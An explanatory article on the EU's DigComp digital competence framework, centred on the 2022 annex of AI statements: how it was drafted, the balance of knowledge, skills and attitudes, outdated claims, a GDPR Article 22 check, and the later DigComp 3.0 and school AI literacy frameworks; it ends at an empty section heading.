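# DigComp 2.2: the 2022 addition of AI competences to the European digital competence framework

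## The European digital competence framework and its 2022 revision

The European Digital Competence Framework (DigComp) is the European Commission's reference description of what people need to know and be able to do with digital technology. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, began work on it in December 2010 for the Commission's education department, published the first edition in 2013, and revised it in 2016, 2017, 2022 and 2025. The 2022 edition, *DigComp 2.2* (Vuorikari, Kluzer and Punie, 2022), added artificial intelligence to the framework. It gives more than 250 new examples of knowledge, skills and attitudes, some of them about everyday interactions with AI systems such as search engines, chatbots and voice assistants.

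DigComp supplies a common vocabulary for digital skills, and its users decide how much of it to adopt. Ministries and training providers use it to plan curricula, and the French education ministry and the Flemish education department, among others, have made their own adaptations. Jobseekers can list their digital skills under DigComp's headings in the online Europass CV, the EU's standard format. A self-assessment test, available in all EU languages, suggests courses to those who take it. The Joint Research Centre counted 27 relevant certification schemes in the EU in 2025. It had also studied whether a European Digital Skills Certificate could work as a quality label for such schemes, and found in 2024 that demand was limited and that the label would be complex and costly to introduce.

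DigComp's most politically important use is in statistics. The EU wants at least 80% of its population to have basic digital skills by 2030, and it tracks progress with the Digital Skills Indicator, which is structured around DigComp. Vuorikari, Jerzak and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Measuring Digital Skills across the EU*. In a survey, a representative sample of people aged 16 to 74 report what they have recently done with the internet and with software, and the indicator uses 30 such activities as proxies for skills. One activity is enough for a basic level in information and data literacy, so anyone who has looked up a product online in the past three months reaches that level. The overall basic level requires a basic level in all five of DigComp's areas. The indicator covers 12 of DigComp's 21 competences and does not measure knowledge or attitudes.

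*State of the Digital Decade 2026* (Misheva, 2026) reports that about 60% of Europeans have basic digital skills by this measure. On current trends, the share will be 68% in 2030 and will not reach the target until 2037. Misheva adds that the target dates from a "pre-AI era", so even meeting it might not give people the competence they will need in practice.

### One competence, layer by layer

DigComp defines a competence as a combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes. Its 21 competences fall into five areas. Three cover particular activities: handling information and data, communicating and working with others, and creating content. The other two, safety and problem solving, apply to any use of digital technology. Each competence has five layers, which the JRC calls dimensions. Competence 1.2, on evaluating data, information and digital content, is a useful example because AI affects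 it directly.

Dimension 1 is the area, here information and data literacy. Dimension 2 gives the title and a short description: the person can judge how credible and reliable a source is, and can interpret and evaluate its content. Dimension 3 divides this ability into eight levels of proficiency. At higher levels the tasks are harder, the person works more independently, and the kind of thinking changes, from remembering at the bottom to creating at the top. At level 1 a person can detect, with guidance, whether common sources are credible. The task at level 2 is worded identically, but the person needs help only now and then. At level 4 they analyse and compare sources independently, and at level 6 they assess them critically in complex contexts, taking other people's needs into account. At level 8 they solve problems with many interacting factors and propose new ideas to the field.

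Dimension 4 gives examples, and competence 1.2 has fifteen: seven of knowledge, five of skills and three of attitudes. The knowledge examples include knowing what a deepfake is, the skills include telling sponsored content from other content even when the sponsorship is not labelled, and the attitudes include willingness to check a fact. Four of the fifteen are labelled "AI". One is the deepfake example, and the others cover algorithms that may embody a commercial or political message, biased data (a search about occupations that returns male bus drivers and female sales staff), and recommendations that reinforce what a user already believes.

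Dimension 5 gives use cases for each competence, one from working life and one from education. In the working-life use case for competence 1.2, a jobseeker, with an employment adviser's help, picks out from a list the job portals that people commonly use because their offers are reliable. This use case illustrates only level 1. Use cases for the next competence illustrate level 2, those for the competence after that illustrate level 3, and so on through the framework.

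### Why version 2.2 changed only the examples

The JRC changes the first digit of the version number when it significantly revises the areas or the competences and their descriptions, and the second when it revises the levels, examples or use cases. By 2020, it had revised four of these five layers.

| Layer | What it holds | Revision before 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | Areas | 2016 (version 2.0) |
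| Dimension 2 | Competence titles and descriptions | 2016 (version 2.0) |
| Dimension 3 | Proficiency levels | 2017 (version 2.1) |
| Dimension 4 | Examples of knowledge, skills and attitudes | None |
| Dimension 5 | Use cases | 2017 (version 2.1) |

Version 2.2 therefore could not add a 22nd competence on AI or rework the existing 21. The numbering would have allowed new levels or use cases, but the JRC updated only Dimension 4, which the two earlier revisions had left unchanged.

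The framework's design also gave a reason to put AI in Dimension 4. In 2016 the JRC had replaced references to particular devices and applications in the competence descriptions with "digital technologies" and "digital environments", so that the framework would go out of date more slowly. Dimension 4 can still name specific examples, such as Siri, Google Translate and facial recognition. This arrangement keeps the upper layers stable, but the examples go out of date first. It also meant that the revision did not affect the skills indicator, which follows the 2016 model, counts only activities and includes none that mention AI.

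### The commitment to add AI

By this time, DigComp had fallen behind the EU's own definition of digital competence. In 2018 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had recommended that people be able to recognise and engage effectively with artificial intelligence and robots. The 2017 edition of DigComp did not set out in detail what that would involve.

The European Commission promised this update in its *Digital Education Action Plan 2021-2027*, dated 30 September 2020. The Commission wrote that everyone should acquire a basic understanding of new technologies, including AI, so that they can engage with them "positively, critically and safely" and be aware of problems of ethics, environmental sustainability, privacy, children's rights, discrimination and bias. The passage cites no measurement of how much Europeans then understood about AI. Under Action 8, the Commission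 promised to update DigComp "with a view to including AI and data-related skills" and to support AI learning materials for schools and training organisations. Action 9 was the certificate, which later met with little demand.

A reference framework suited the purpose because the Member States control what their schools teach, and the Commission can offer them only common tools, guidance and money. According to the European Commission's page on Action 8, *Updating the European Digital Competence Framework*, the aim is to make all citizens confident, critical and responsible users of AI-driven technologies. That is a large aim for a list of examples, which could serve it only if teachers and course designers used them.

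### From working groups to a public survey

The revision started in December 2020 with a call for volunteers. They joined the DigComp Community of Practice, an online forum that the association ALL DIGITAL hosts for people who work with the framework. The community grew from 120 members in early January 2021 to almost 400, from 48 countries, by late April (ALL DIGITAL, *12 working groups and 400 members in the DigComp community of practice*, 2021).

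After an online opening event in mid-January, the volunteers formed 12 working groups of 16 to 64 people, and most of them joined more than one. One group covered AI, and others included data literacy, the Internet of Things, programming, privacy, teleworking and accessibility. Each group had to identify what new developments required of citizens and propose matching examples. The groups drew on policy documents, existing course materials and what Vuorikari and colleagues call a "wide-but-shallow" review of academic and other literature.

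The published account preserves three early requirements on AI. Citizens should be aware that AI has many uses and can affect various parts of their lives. They should be able to interact with everyday technologies that rely on it, for example by speaking to Siri or Alexa or by accepting an automatic email reply such as "OK, thanks!". And they should be wary, because many AI systems collect data on their interactions to improve a service or manipulate behaviour. The second early requirement is very easy to meet. The requirements at the start of the finished AI annex go much further and include configuring and supervising AI systems, understanding their limitations, and keeping human agency and control. The third early requirement resembles the example about commercial and political messages in competence 1.2.

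From March 2021 the groups sorted their requirements under the 21 competences and began to turn them into examples. At this point the AI group merged with those on the Internet of Things, data literacy, programming and personal data, to get a better overall picture and decide more easily where each example belonged. The merger probably helps to explain why so many of the AI examples are about what data a system collects, what it infers and who else may see the data.

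Participation also narrowed. SOLIDAR Foundation's *Attuning the European Digital Competence Framework (DigComp) to present realities* describes some 400 stakeholders, including learners, divided into 12 groups. SOLIDAR is a partner of All Digital and welcomed the result. Vuorikari and colleagues report that a core of very committed experts did much of the work as it became more conceptual, and that the group leaders received a small grant. Over the summer, JRC staff, a few experts and some remaining group members settled the wording and checked whether the new requirements still fitted the 21 competences. The exercise showed where the model might need changing, but any such change had to wait for a later edition.

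On 22 September 2021 the JRC discussed the draft with UNESCO, UNICEF, the World Bank, several universities and other EU bodies. They considered broad questions, including whether the statements covered these organisations' priority themes and how DigComp could support digital skills worldwide. The European Commission counts two international online meetings and writes that the participants "agreed upon" the AI and data content there. The fuller account suggests a looser agreement, since a public survey was still to come and the drafters later discarded a good part of the material.

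That survey was open to anyone and ran from 9 November to 22 December 2021. It presented 373 draft examples, with one questionnaire for each competence, four more on AI and one on telework. Respondents judged each example's clarity and relevance to DigComp. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) received 447 replies and discarded about 30% of the examples. The JRC's *DigComp 2.2* appeared on 17 March 2022, with 259 numbered examples in the main framework.

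### How much the process can show

The 447 replies came from self-selected respondents, so they are weak evidence of public endorsement. Representatives of organisations sent 231 of them, individual experts sent 170, and students sent four. Among the organisations, education and training institutions were the largest group at 25%, followed by government bodies at 17%. These respondents had a professional interest in digital skills, and many would go on to use the framework. Their opinions on whether an example is relevant and readable are useful, but they are poor evidence about the public whose competence the examples describe.

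The replies are also few once divided among the questionnaires. The JRC set a minimum of 15 replies for each competence. If the 447 replies are the total for all 26 questionnaires, as that threshold suggests, each questionnaire drew about 17 on average, and one person may have submitted several of the replies.

The drafters used the ranking as a guide and in some cases followed their own editorial judgement instead, which seems reasonable given so few replies. They departed further from the ranking on AI. The working groups had produced more than 80 AI examples, and the JRC published 73 of them in a separate annex, 35 of which also appear in the main framework. The survey therefore had more influence over where an AI example appeared than over whether it was published.

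The larger gap is that nobody tested the examples on learners. The process checked whether the examples were relevant and clear, but it had no step that could show whether people already know these things, whether a course can teach them, or whether someone who has learned them deals any better with an AI system. The JRC had commissioned work that included this kind of testing before. For DigCompSat, an 82-item self-assessment questionnaire commissioned in 2019, the contractor ran pilots with more than 600 people in Ireland, Spain and Latvia and analysed the results statistically. That work predates the AI examples, so it is not evidence for them.

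### What the JRC itself says the examples are

Vuorikari and colleagues set limits on their list of examples that are easy to overlook when others quote it. Each competence covers more than the ten to fifteen statements printed under it, and the statements are not learning outcomes that every citizen should achieve. A course designer may base learning objectives on them, but must write those objectives and supply the content, learning activities and assessment.

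The examples are not assigned to proficiency levels, so nothing links the fifteen examples for competence 1.2 to its eight levels. Knowing the word "deepfake" is plainly easier than analysing where a stream of social media posts comes from. The drafters acknowledge that the examples vary in difficulty but warn against using this variation to measure anyone's progress. For the same reason, the list is not a tool for assessment or self-reflection. Two training providers could both teach "the DigComp AI competences" in good faith, yet choose different statements, teach them at different levels and certify quite different abilities.

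The 2024 feasibility study on the European certificate recommended developing learning outcomes for DigComp. Version 2.2 already describes what a person can do at each of the eight levels of a competence, and the JRC counts these 168 descriptions, unchanged since 2017, as learning outcomes. But the descriptions are general, and the drafters did not assign any of the new examples, including those on AI, to a level. DigComp 3.0 introduced a new set of learning outcomes in 2025.

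## The 73 statements on citizens interacting with AI systems

Annex 2 of *DigComp 2.2*, "Citizens interacting with AI systems", lists 73 statements over six pages, numbered AI 01 to AI 73. Its main authors are Riina Vuorikari, the lead investigator for DigComp 2.2, who worked at the JRC until August 2022, and Wayne Holmes, who studies AI in education at University College London. Each statement ends with the number of the competence it illustrates, so a teacher updating a lesson on online privacy can find the relevant AI examples.

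Vuorikari and Holmes write that the annex describes how people interact with AI systems "rather than focusing on the knowledge about Artificial Intelligence per se". Many statements therefore start from something people encounter in daily life, such as a social media feed, a voice assistant or a refused loan. They warn that the list is not a ready-made curriculum. It leaves out topics that a course on AI might begin with, such as what AI is, its history and its different types.

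This choice is practical because people can learn to distrust the first search result, or to switch off location tracking, without knowing what a neural network is, and most of them will use AI without ever studying it. However, users who do not know how a system produces its answers have little basis for judging those answers when it fails in an unfamiliar way. Someone who has learned only how to phrase a question, for example, has no reason to check a quotation from a chatbot, because they do not know that it composes its text from patterns in its training data.

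Although Vuorikari and Holmes chose to focus on interaction with AI, they also included some general facts about the technology. Between AI 18 and AI 19 they printed an unnumbered definition from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, of AI as machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions. AI 20 distinguishes machine learning from other types of AI.

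### The five themes

The first theme, what AI systems do and do not do, has 14 statements. AI 01 is about being able to identify areas where AI could bring benefits, such as diagnosing disease earlier or detecting pests on crops. AI 09 covers systems that try to detect people's moods from their online posts, which is controversial and not always accurate. According to AI 14, satellite navigation does not use AI to find the user's position, though it may use it to calculate the route. In a working draft from October 2021, Vuorikari and colleagues credit this example to Elements of AI, a free online course.

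The 14 statements on how AI systems work are mostly about data and the people behind the systems. AI 17 states that sensors in phones, cameras and wearable devices generate large amounts of data that can train an AI system. AI 19 describes AI as a product of human decisions, since people choose and clean the data, design the algorithms and train the models. AI 28 distinguishes processing in the cloud from processing on the user's device. None of the 14 explains how a model learns from examples, though AI 21 comes closest by mentioning that some models are trained on huge amounts of data.

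The largest theme, with 19 statements, is about interacting with AI systems and contains most of the practical advice. A person who wants better film recommendations can rate films (AI 33), and should know that ignoring a suggestion may also count as a signal (AI 34). Machine translation is good enough for the gist of a document, but healthcare or diplomacy may need something more precise (AI 36). Nine of the 19 are about privacy and personal data. In AI 43, for example, someone uses a voice assistant to control a robot vacuum cleaner and considers whether companies, governments or criminals could access the data.

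The fourth theme has nine statements on challenges and five on ethics. Several seem unusually pointed for an official publication. According to AI 56, AI developers typically come from narrow demographic backgrounds, so their systems may be less sensitive to the needs of women, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities. AI 57 mentions the low-cost labour used to label training images. AI 58 describes a readiness to consider where AI recommendations should not be used without human intervention, such as in sentencing criminals.

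The last 12 statements cover attitudes to human agency and control. AI 67 is openness to reporting errors and biases in AI systems, and AI 69 is willingness to join campaigns or other collective action to change AI products. AI 70 is the view that sometimes the best way to control an AI system is to turn it off or not to use it.

### Why some statements appear only in the annex

A red dot marks the 35 statements that also appear in the main framework. The drafters put the full list in an annex because they wanted to share more examples on a new topic and space in the main framework was limited. Eight AI statements are coded to competence 5.2, on identifying needs and technological responses, which has only ten examples of all kinds in the main framework. If the drafters had added the missing AI statements there, more than half of that list would have been about AI.

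The dots are not fully reliable. AI 32 and AI 62 are identical and both have a dot, so the 35 dots mark only 34 different examples. AI 02 has no dot, yet it appears in the main framework as example 228. The main framework has its own "(AI)" label, which also occurs 35 times, but on a slightly different set of examples. The example on fingerprints and face images (AI 40) lacks the label. Example 50 has the label but is missing from the annex, although it describes one of the more useful skills in the revision, recognising signs that one is talking to a chatbot and not to a human.

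### A list weighted towards awareness

The wording of the annex's statements shows whether each describes knowledge, a skill or an attitude, though the annex does not sort them this way. In *DigComp 2.2*, knowledge examples begin with phrases such as "Aware of" or "Knows about", skills with "Knows how to" or "Able to", and attitudes with "Open to" or "Weighs the benefits and risks". Sorted this way, the 73 statements divide as follows.

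| Theme | Statements | Knowledge | Skills | Attitudes | Marked as in the main framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI systems do | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| How they work | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Interacting with them | 19 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| Challenges and ethics | 14 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Human agency and control | 12 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 73 | 46 | 9 | 18 | 35 |

Knowledge statements make up 63% of the list, and 39 of the 73 begin with "Aware". Only nine describe a skill, and the main framework classes one of those, the ability to name examples of AI systems (AI 02), as knowledge. This emphasis on knowledge is a weakness in a text about interacting with AI. A person could be aware of everything in the fourth theme, including bias, opaque algorithms and deepfakes, without being able to do anything about them. Awareness is also hard to assess, because a learner may seem aware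 just by repeating the statement.

The imbalance also fits poorly with the annex's own standard. Vuorikari and Holmes open with a short list of requirements that includes two skills, one of which is to "configure, supervise and adapt AI systems", for instance by overriding them. AI 35, on changing the settings that let a system track the user, covers configuring, but no statement describes a skill of supervising an AI system or correcting its work.

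The statements are examples and were not meant to be balanced or complete, so a missing skill is not an error. DigComp 2.2 sets no fixed split between knowledge, skills and attitudes because some competences depend more on knowledge and others more on skills. The selection for the main framework, marked with red dots, is also more even, with seven of the nine skills and 17 of the 46 knowledge statements. A good teacher can turn a knowledge statement such as "aware that search results may be biased" into an exercise. But course designers who treat the annex as a map of the subject will find plenty to explain and few skills for learners to practise.

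The statements are also split unevenly across competence areas, with 23 in communication and collaboration, 20 in problem solving, 14 in information and data literacy, nine in safety and seven in digital content creation. The figure for problem solving is misleading because many of its statements have little to do with solving problems. The statement that humans design and train AI (AI 19) is filed under solving technical problems, and the statement that most AI is unseen software (AI 22) is filed under identifying gaps in one's own competence. None of the 21 competences naturally covered general knowledge about AI, and the drafters could not add a new competence in this revision.

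The annex lists at least one AI statement for every competence, but the only one under health and well-being (AI 11) is about saving energy on home heating. The main framework uses almost the same sentence as an example of protecting the environment, where it clearly belongs, so the annex probably gives it the wrong competence code. If so, the annex has no AI statement for health and well-being.

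### What the drafters cut after October 2021

The list was less weighted towards knowledge in the working draft of 8 October 2021. Vuorikari and colleagues had 95 statements, which the draft's headings sorted into 52 of knowledge, 18 skills and 25 attitudes. The published list has six fewer knowledge statements, seven fewer attitudes and half as many skills. The comparison is approximate because the published figures depend on wording and some statements changed category. For example, reporting errors in AI systems was a skill in the draft and became an attitude, "Open to contribute", in AI 67.

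Some of the skills the drafters cut would be useful today, including choosing and using AI applications to create new content, such as images and music, and using AI to edit content, for example by generating piano chords. AI 38 remains, but it covers incorporating AI-edited content into one's own work, which begins after the tool has produced its output. The drafters also cut the ability to develop and deploy AI systems, which was sensible for a framework aimed at the whole population.

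Several statements also became milder. In the draft, a person "expects" AI systems to empower human beings, "not vice versa", but in AI 32 the person is only open to AI systems that support human decisions. Another draft statement described being vigilant about proper oversight, which became being ready to contemplate ethical questions in AI 58. The draft version of AI 01 covered benefits and risks, including surveillance and the denial of civil rights, but the published version covers only benefits. AI 68 still covers co-designing AI services but omits the draft's warning about "the many ways in which AI systems might undermine human rights and welfare".

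The change was uneven, since the statement on collective action became slightly firmer and the annex still contains plenty of criticism of AI. The cuts and rewording may reflect the public survey, which opened a month after this draft, or the editors may have wanted shorter sentences. The published attitudes promote openness to AI more often than making demands of it.

### The annex against the AI of late 2026

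AI 05 has aged best. It describes AI systems that automatically create texts, essays, tweets, music and images from existing content, with results that may be difficult to tell from human work. Vuorikari and colleagues published it in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the idea was already in the October draft. Systems that could write passable essays existed, though few members of the public had used one, so the statement was more a good observation than a prediction. AI 23, which describes the development and impact of AI as "still very unclear", also remains sound advice.

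AI 26 is one of three other statements that would now mislead a learner. Under AI 26, AI systems easily find patterns in huge amounts of data, while humans easily understand, decide what to do and apply human values, which AI systems "are not able to do". Whether AI systems understand anything is still disputed. But AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, choosing the steps themselves, so the flat claim that AI cannot decide what to do is wrong. The claim is also unsafe, because people who believe it have no reason to watch what an agent decides.

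According to AI 29, questions to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa must be unambiguous and clearly spoken. That was good advice for the assistants of 2021, but current ones can handle vague or badly worded requests and can ask what the user meant. The wording of a request still affects the answer, so a teacher could keep that point and replace the example. Giving the system enough context and checking its answers now matter more than clear pronunciation.

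AI 72 describes a disposition to keep learning about AI, which is unobjectionable, but there is a problem with its examples of what to learn. One is the difference between today's AI, "capable of narrow tasks such as game playing", and artificial general intelligence, which "still remains science fiction". A single model now writes software, translates, analyses images and answers medical questions, so "narrow" no longer describes the AI that most people meet. The definition of general intelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence was also unusual, since many researchers use the term for AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Leading AI companies openly aim to build general intelligence, and experts disagree about how close it is. Learners need to know about that disagreement, which the label "science fiction" hides.

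The omissions matter more than the outdated examples. No statement warns that a chatbot can give a fluent, confident answer that is false. AI 48 mentions misinformation, but as a possible result of algorithms with a commercial or political message, and AI 51 covers deepfakes, which people usually make on purpose. A chatbot can give a false answer without anyone intending to deceive or promote a message. The main framework's general advice on checking information helps only partly, because it tells people to find the author or source and judge their credibility. A chatbot's answer may have no identifiable author, and the sources it names may not exist or may not support the claim.

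The statements also omit AI agents. In AI 32, the system makes a recommendation and the user decides whether to act on it. An agent can send an email, make a purchase or change a file on its own. Users need to decide beforehand what it may do without approval, limit its access to accounts and money, and know how to undo its actions. The settings in AI 35 concern what data a system may collect, and the vacuum cleaner in AI 43 illustrates privacy. AI 70, on turning a system off, still applies but helps little after an agent has acted.

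Both gaps result from the kind of AI that people mostly encountered in 2021. At least eleven statements are about search results, feeds, advertising or recommendations. Seven mention content that AI has created or edited, and only one of those, AI 38, is a skill. The drafters could hardly have described how to use products that did not yet exist. The JRC returned to generative AI in DigComp 3.0, but teachers who still work from the 2022 annex have to fill these gaps themselves.

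### Checking AI 64 against the GDPR

AI 64 is a statement of law, so it can be checked more strictly than the rest. According to AI 64, every EU citizen has a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. For example, a customer whose credit application is refused by an automatic system can ask for a person to review the decision. The right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

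AI 64 omits two limits that the article places on this right. First, according to the legal text in The DPO Centre's *Article 22*, the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. A refused loan can qualify, but a film recommendation does not. Second, an organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. AI 64 is also too narrow in one respect, because the right belongs to anyone whose data the GDPR covers, whatever their citizenship.

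Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, explains that safeguards must be in place where an exception applies, and that these may include the right to obtain human intervention. In the credit example, a lender that can rely on the contract exception may therefore let software refuse the application, as long as the applicant can then bring in a person. AI 64 combines a right not to face the automated decision at all with a right to have a person review it afterwards. A learner who remembers only the first right will expect more protection than the law gives. The second is more useful to teach, with the warning that it applies only to decisions with serious effects.

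Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right of the individual. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) explains that both readings are possible and that the choice has far-reaching consequences for companies, public authorities and the people affected. If it is a prohibition, organisations must not make such automated decisions unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. If it is a right that individuals must invoke, their protection depends on knowing about it, which makes a statement like AI 64 much more important. The wording of AI 64 fits the second reading, though a one-sentence example can hardly settle the question.

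The law may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reads the current Article 22 as a general ban with listed exceptions and objects that the Commission wants to move away from the ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states no longer included this change in March 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 22 October 2026) reported that the Council had agreed its negotiating position, but talks still had to wait for the European Parliament to agree its own. Until the Council and Parliament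 agree on a final text and it takes effect, Article 22 and its three exceptions remain the law that AI 64 should describe.

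## The debate over AI literacy and the 2025 edition, DigComp 3.0

DigComp 2.2 places every AI statement under one of the framework's 21 general competences, so it treats dealing with AI as part of digital competence. Many researchers instead treat AI literacy as a separate subject with its own definition and list of competences. The choice affects who teaches AI in a school, how much time they have for it and what a general certificate in digital skills should cover.

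### A separate subject or part of digital competence

The most widely used definition of AI literacy comes from a 2020 paper by Duri Long and Brian Magerko. According to Wikipedia's *AI literacy*, they define it as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. This definition doesn't require separate lessons on AI, but it doesn't tie competence with AI to wider digital competence either. Others have since written frameworks, questionnaires and curricula for AI alone. *DigComp 3.0* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025) draws on several of these, including a UNESCO survey of government-endorsed AI curricula that contains 222 learning outcomes.

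The definitions still differ. The OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* describes AI literacy as the knowledge, skills and attitudes that let learners understand how AI systems work, evaluate their output critically, and use them ethically and creatively. The 2020 definition does not mention ethics or how AI works. The European Commission, the OECD's partner in writing a framework for schools, describes AI literacy in *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* (2026) as what people need "to thrive in a world influenced by AI". A teacher could write a test from the OECD's wording, but it is hard to see how to test a pupil against the Commission's. The Commission's announcement also lists the lack of a shared definition among the obstacles to teaching AI. The AI Act adds a legal definition.

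The case for a separate subject is strongest for knowledge about AI that has no natural place in a general framework. DigComp 2.2 had to put some of this knowledge under competences that did not fit, and when topics are scattered in this way, it can easily happen that no teacher is responsible for them. A learner might see a dozen AI examples in lessons on privacy, search and copyright without anyone explaining how a model produces its output, which is the knowledge that connects the examples.

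One argument for keeping AI within digital competence is that, as Cosgrove and Cachia point out, AI increasingly comes built into existing technologies, and competence with AI builds on other digital competence. One of their examples is a meeting tool that can take notes automatically. Before switching this on, a person has to consider what kind of record the meeting needs, whether the others consent and whether the topic is too sensitive. Most of this is ordinary judgement about privacy and working with other people, which a separate AI course would have to teach again.

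Much therefore depends on how much people need to learn that applies only to AI. A few cautions about chatbots would fit into existing lessons. If everyone also needs to know how models learn from data and how to supervise them, there may be enough material for a separate subject.

### What the JRC changed in 2025

When the Joint Research Centre (JRC) published DigComp 3.0 on 27 November 2025, it kept AI inside the general framework. In a consultation that April, about 260 people attended online sessions and 174 answered a survey. Most supported this approach, though a minority wanted AI competence to be a separate area. The JRC considered a separate module impractical because it wanted continuity with version 2.2. That is a reasonable concern for a framework that, by its own count, at least 22 Member States have adopted, but it does not address the educational argument. The consultation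 is also weak evidence, since 70% of the participants already used DigComp and had their own reasons to want the structure unchanged.

DigComp 3.0 keeps the five areas and 21 competences but changes some titles and descriptions. "Netiquette" became "Digital behaviour", and "Programming" became "Computational thinking and programming". The competence on interacting *through* digital technologies now also covers interacting *with* them, because people now converse with AI systems as well as each other. Competence 1.2, on evaluating information, now also covers the processes that generate it. The JRC merged the eight proficiency levels into four (Basic, Intermediate, Advanced and Highly advanced) and dropped the use cases.

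The largest addition is a set of 523 learning outcomes. Each belongs to one competence and one proficiency level, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC) classes it as knowledge, a skill or an attitude. The levels fix one of the main weaknesses of version 2.2, whose examples had none. The JRC's *DigComp 3.0 framework data supplement* (2025) provides the outcomes as a spreadsheet, so a course designer can pick out, for instance, all the Basic skills. DigComp 3.0 also adds 362 competence statements, which express the same content more briefly and do not separate knowledge from skills and attitudes.

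To write the outcomes, the JRC asked DigComp users for learning outcomes they had based on the framework. It received 50 submissions and extracted 2,488 outcomes from the 16 most relevant. It then added 391 taken mainly from the examples in DigComp 2.2, including the AI annex, and from the DigCompSat questionnaire, and wrote 38 more to fill gaps. JRC staff used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to propose consistent levels for these 2,917 outcomes and help remove duplicates. Staff reviewed its suggestions, and experts and stakeholders then commented on the shortened list. The 2022 statements were therefore a source for DigComp 3.0, though their wording usually changed.

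DigComp 3.0 adds some AI skills that had no equivalent in DigComp 2.2. People at Intermediate level can write and refine prompts for simple exchanges with an AI system, and at Advanced level they can do so for complex ones. Cosgrove and Cachia also describe someone who wants an AI summary of a long text and has to choose a suitable tool, experiment with prompts and check the summary for accuracy.

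### What the AI labels show

The JRC labels each competence statement and learning outcome by its relevance to AI. "AI-explicit" items mention AI systems, while "AI-implicit" items are relevant to AI systems without mentioning them.

| Label | Competence statements | Learning outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-explicit | 49 | 69 |
| AI-implicit | 246 | 330 |
| Neither | 67 | 124 |
| Total | 362 | 523 |

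The published report gives 50 AI-explicit statements, which the Joint Research Centre later corrected to 49. The Centre also found that one learning outcome duplicates another, leaving 522 distinct outcomes, and that one of the three label counts for outcomes is one too high. It lists these corrections on a separate page but has not changed the report, so the old figures will probably keep circulating.

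Barna (2026) analysed the labels in *We are all designers now* and found that 82% of the competence statements and 76% of the learning outcomes have some relevance to AI. Neither figure is a good measure of how much AI the framework contains, because the "AI-implicit" label is very broad. It applies if AI is one of several tools a person could use, if the tool has AI built in, or if the item concerns how AI systems operate or their personal, ethical or social effects. Managing one's email and moderating a complex online event both qualify. A teacher can see from the label that AI may come up, but not what to teach about it.

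The labels are also inconsistent in places. Caution in interpreting online information is labelled AI-implicit as a competence statement but not AI-relevant as a learning outcome, although the wording is identical. Identifying the basic features of chatbots is labelled only AI-implicit, while writing prompts for them is AI-explicit. Cosgrove and Cachia describe the labels as a broad guide, and they are not reliable enough to be used as more than that.

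The AI-explicit items are more informative and much less evenly spread. Barna found 45% of them, about 22 of the 49, in the four content creation competences. Competence 1.2 has another eight, so five of the 21 competences contain roughly 60% of the statements that mention AI directly. This concentration makes sense because generative AI has most obviously changed how people produce content and decide what to believe. A teacher who wants a short course on AI could start with those five competences, which come close to the separate module that the JRC declined to write.

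### The School AI Literacy Framework

While the JRC was revising DigComp, another part of the Commission was developing a framework for AI alone with the OECD. They released a draft in May 2025, and more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on it. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes a version with 22 competences and a fourth domain called "designing AI". The Commission and the OECD presented the final School AI Literacy Framework, or AILit Framework, on 18 June 2026. It has 19 competences in four domains.

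"Engage with AI" is the largest domain, with seven competences. Pupils learn to recognise where AI is in use, describe how it works without attributing human traits to it, judge its output, and examine its biases and energy use. The other three domains have four competences each. "Create with AI" covers developing ideas with AI, directing it to give useful feedback, and respecting other people's creative work. In "Manage AI", pupils decide whether a task suits AI, divide the work between people and AI, and monitor the results. In "Shape AI", they investigate what a system is for, test it against criteria, and consider how to improve its data and design.

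Each competence has expectations at basic, intermediate and advanced level, each with a classroom scenario. Under the last "Manage AI" competence, for example, advanced pupils set checkpoints, compare progress with agreed criteria and change the division of work if the AI output is off target. The scenario is a publicity campaign on a local issue such as food waste. These pupils are learning to supervise an AI system, a skill missing from the 2022 statements. The competences do not mention AI agents by name, but learning to set checkpoints helps prepare someone to manage one.

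AI can have its own framework without becoming a separate school subject. Rowe (2026), in a launch announcement also called *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that people who commented on the draft wanted a flexible classroom resource rather than an additional subject. The scenarios therefore fit into existing lessons, such as mathematics or history, and some need no computer. This is a sensible compromise, because teachers have one place to look up what pupils should learn about AI and can teach it where it is useful.

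The Commission presents the School AI Literacy Framework as a complement to DigComp 3.0. In 2025 Lidija Kralj, one of the JRC's expert advisers, worked with JRC staff to compare drafts of the two and concluded that DigComp 3.0 adequately covered all the competences in the school framework. This was an internal exercise by people involved in writing DigComp. Two frameworks can also cover the same topics but expect different things of learners.

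Both frameworks include at least one broad claim about the limits of AI that may become outdated. According to the School AI Literacy Framework, AI lacks critical thinking and originality and only simulates them. In DigComp 3.0, learners at Basic level acknowledge that digital technologies can support human creativity but cannot replace it. These claims resemble AI 26 in the 2022 annex, part of which is already wrong. Pupils can learn to check an AI system's work without accepting that it cannot think, and the advice to check would still apply if opinions about machines changed.

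### Judging a chatbot's answer under each framework

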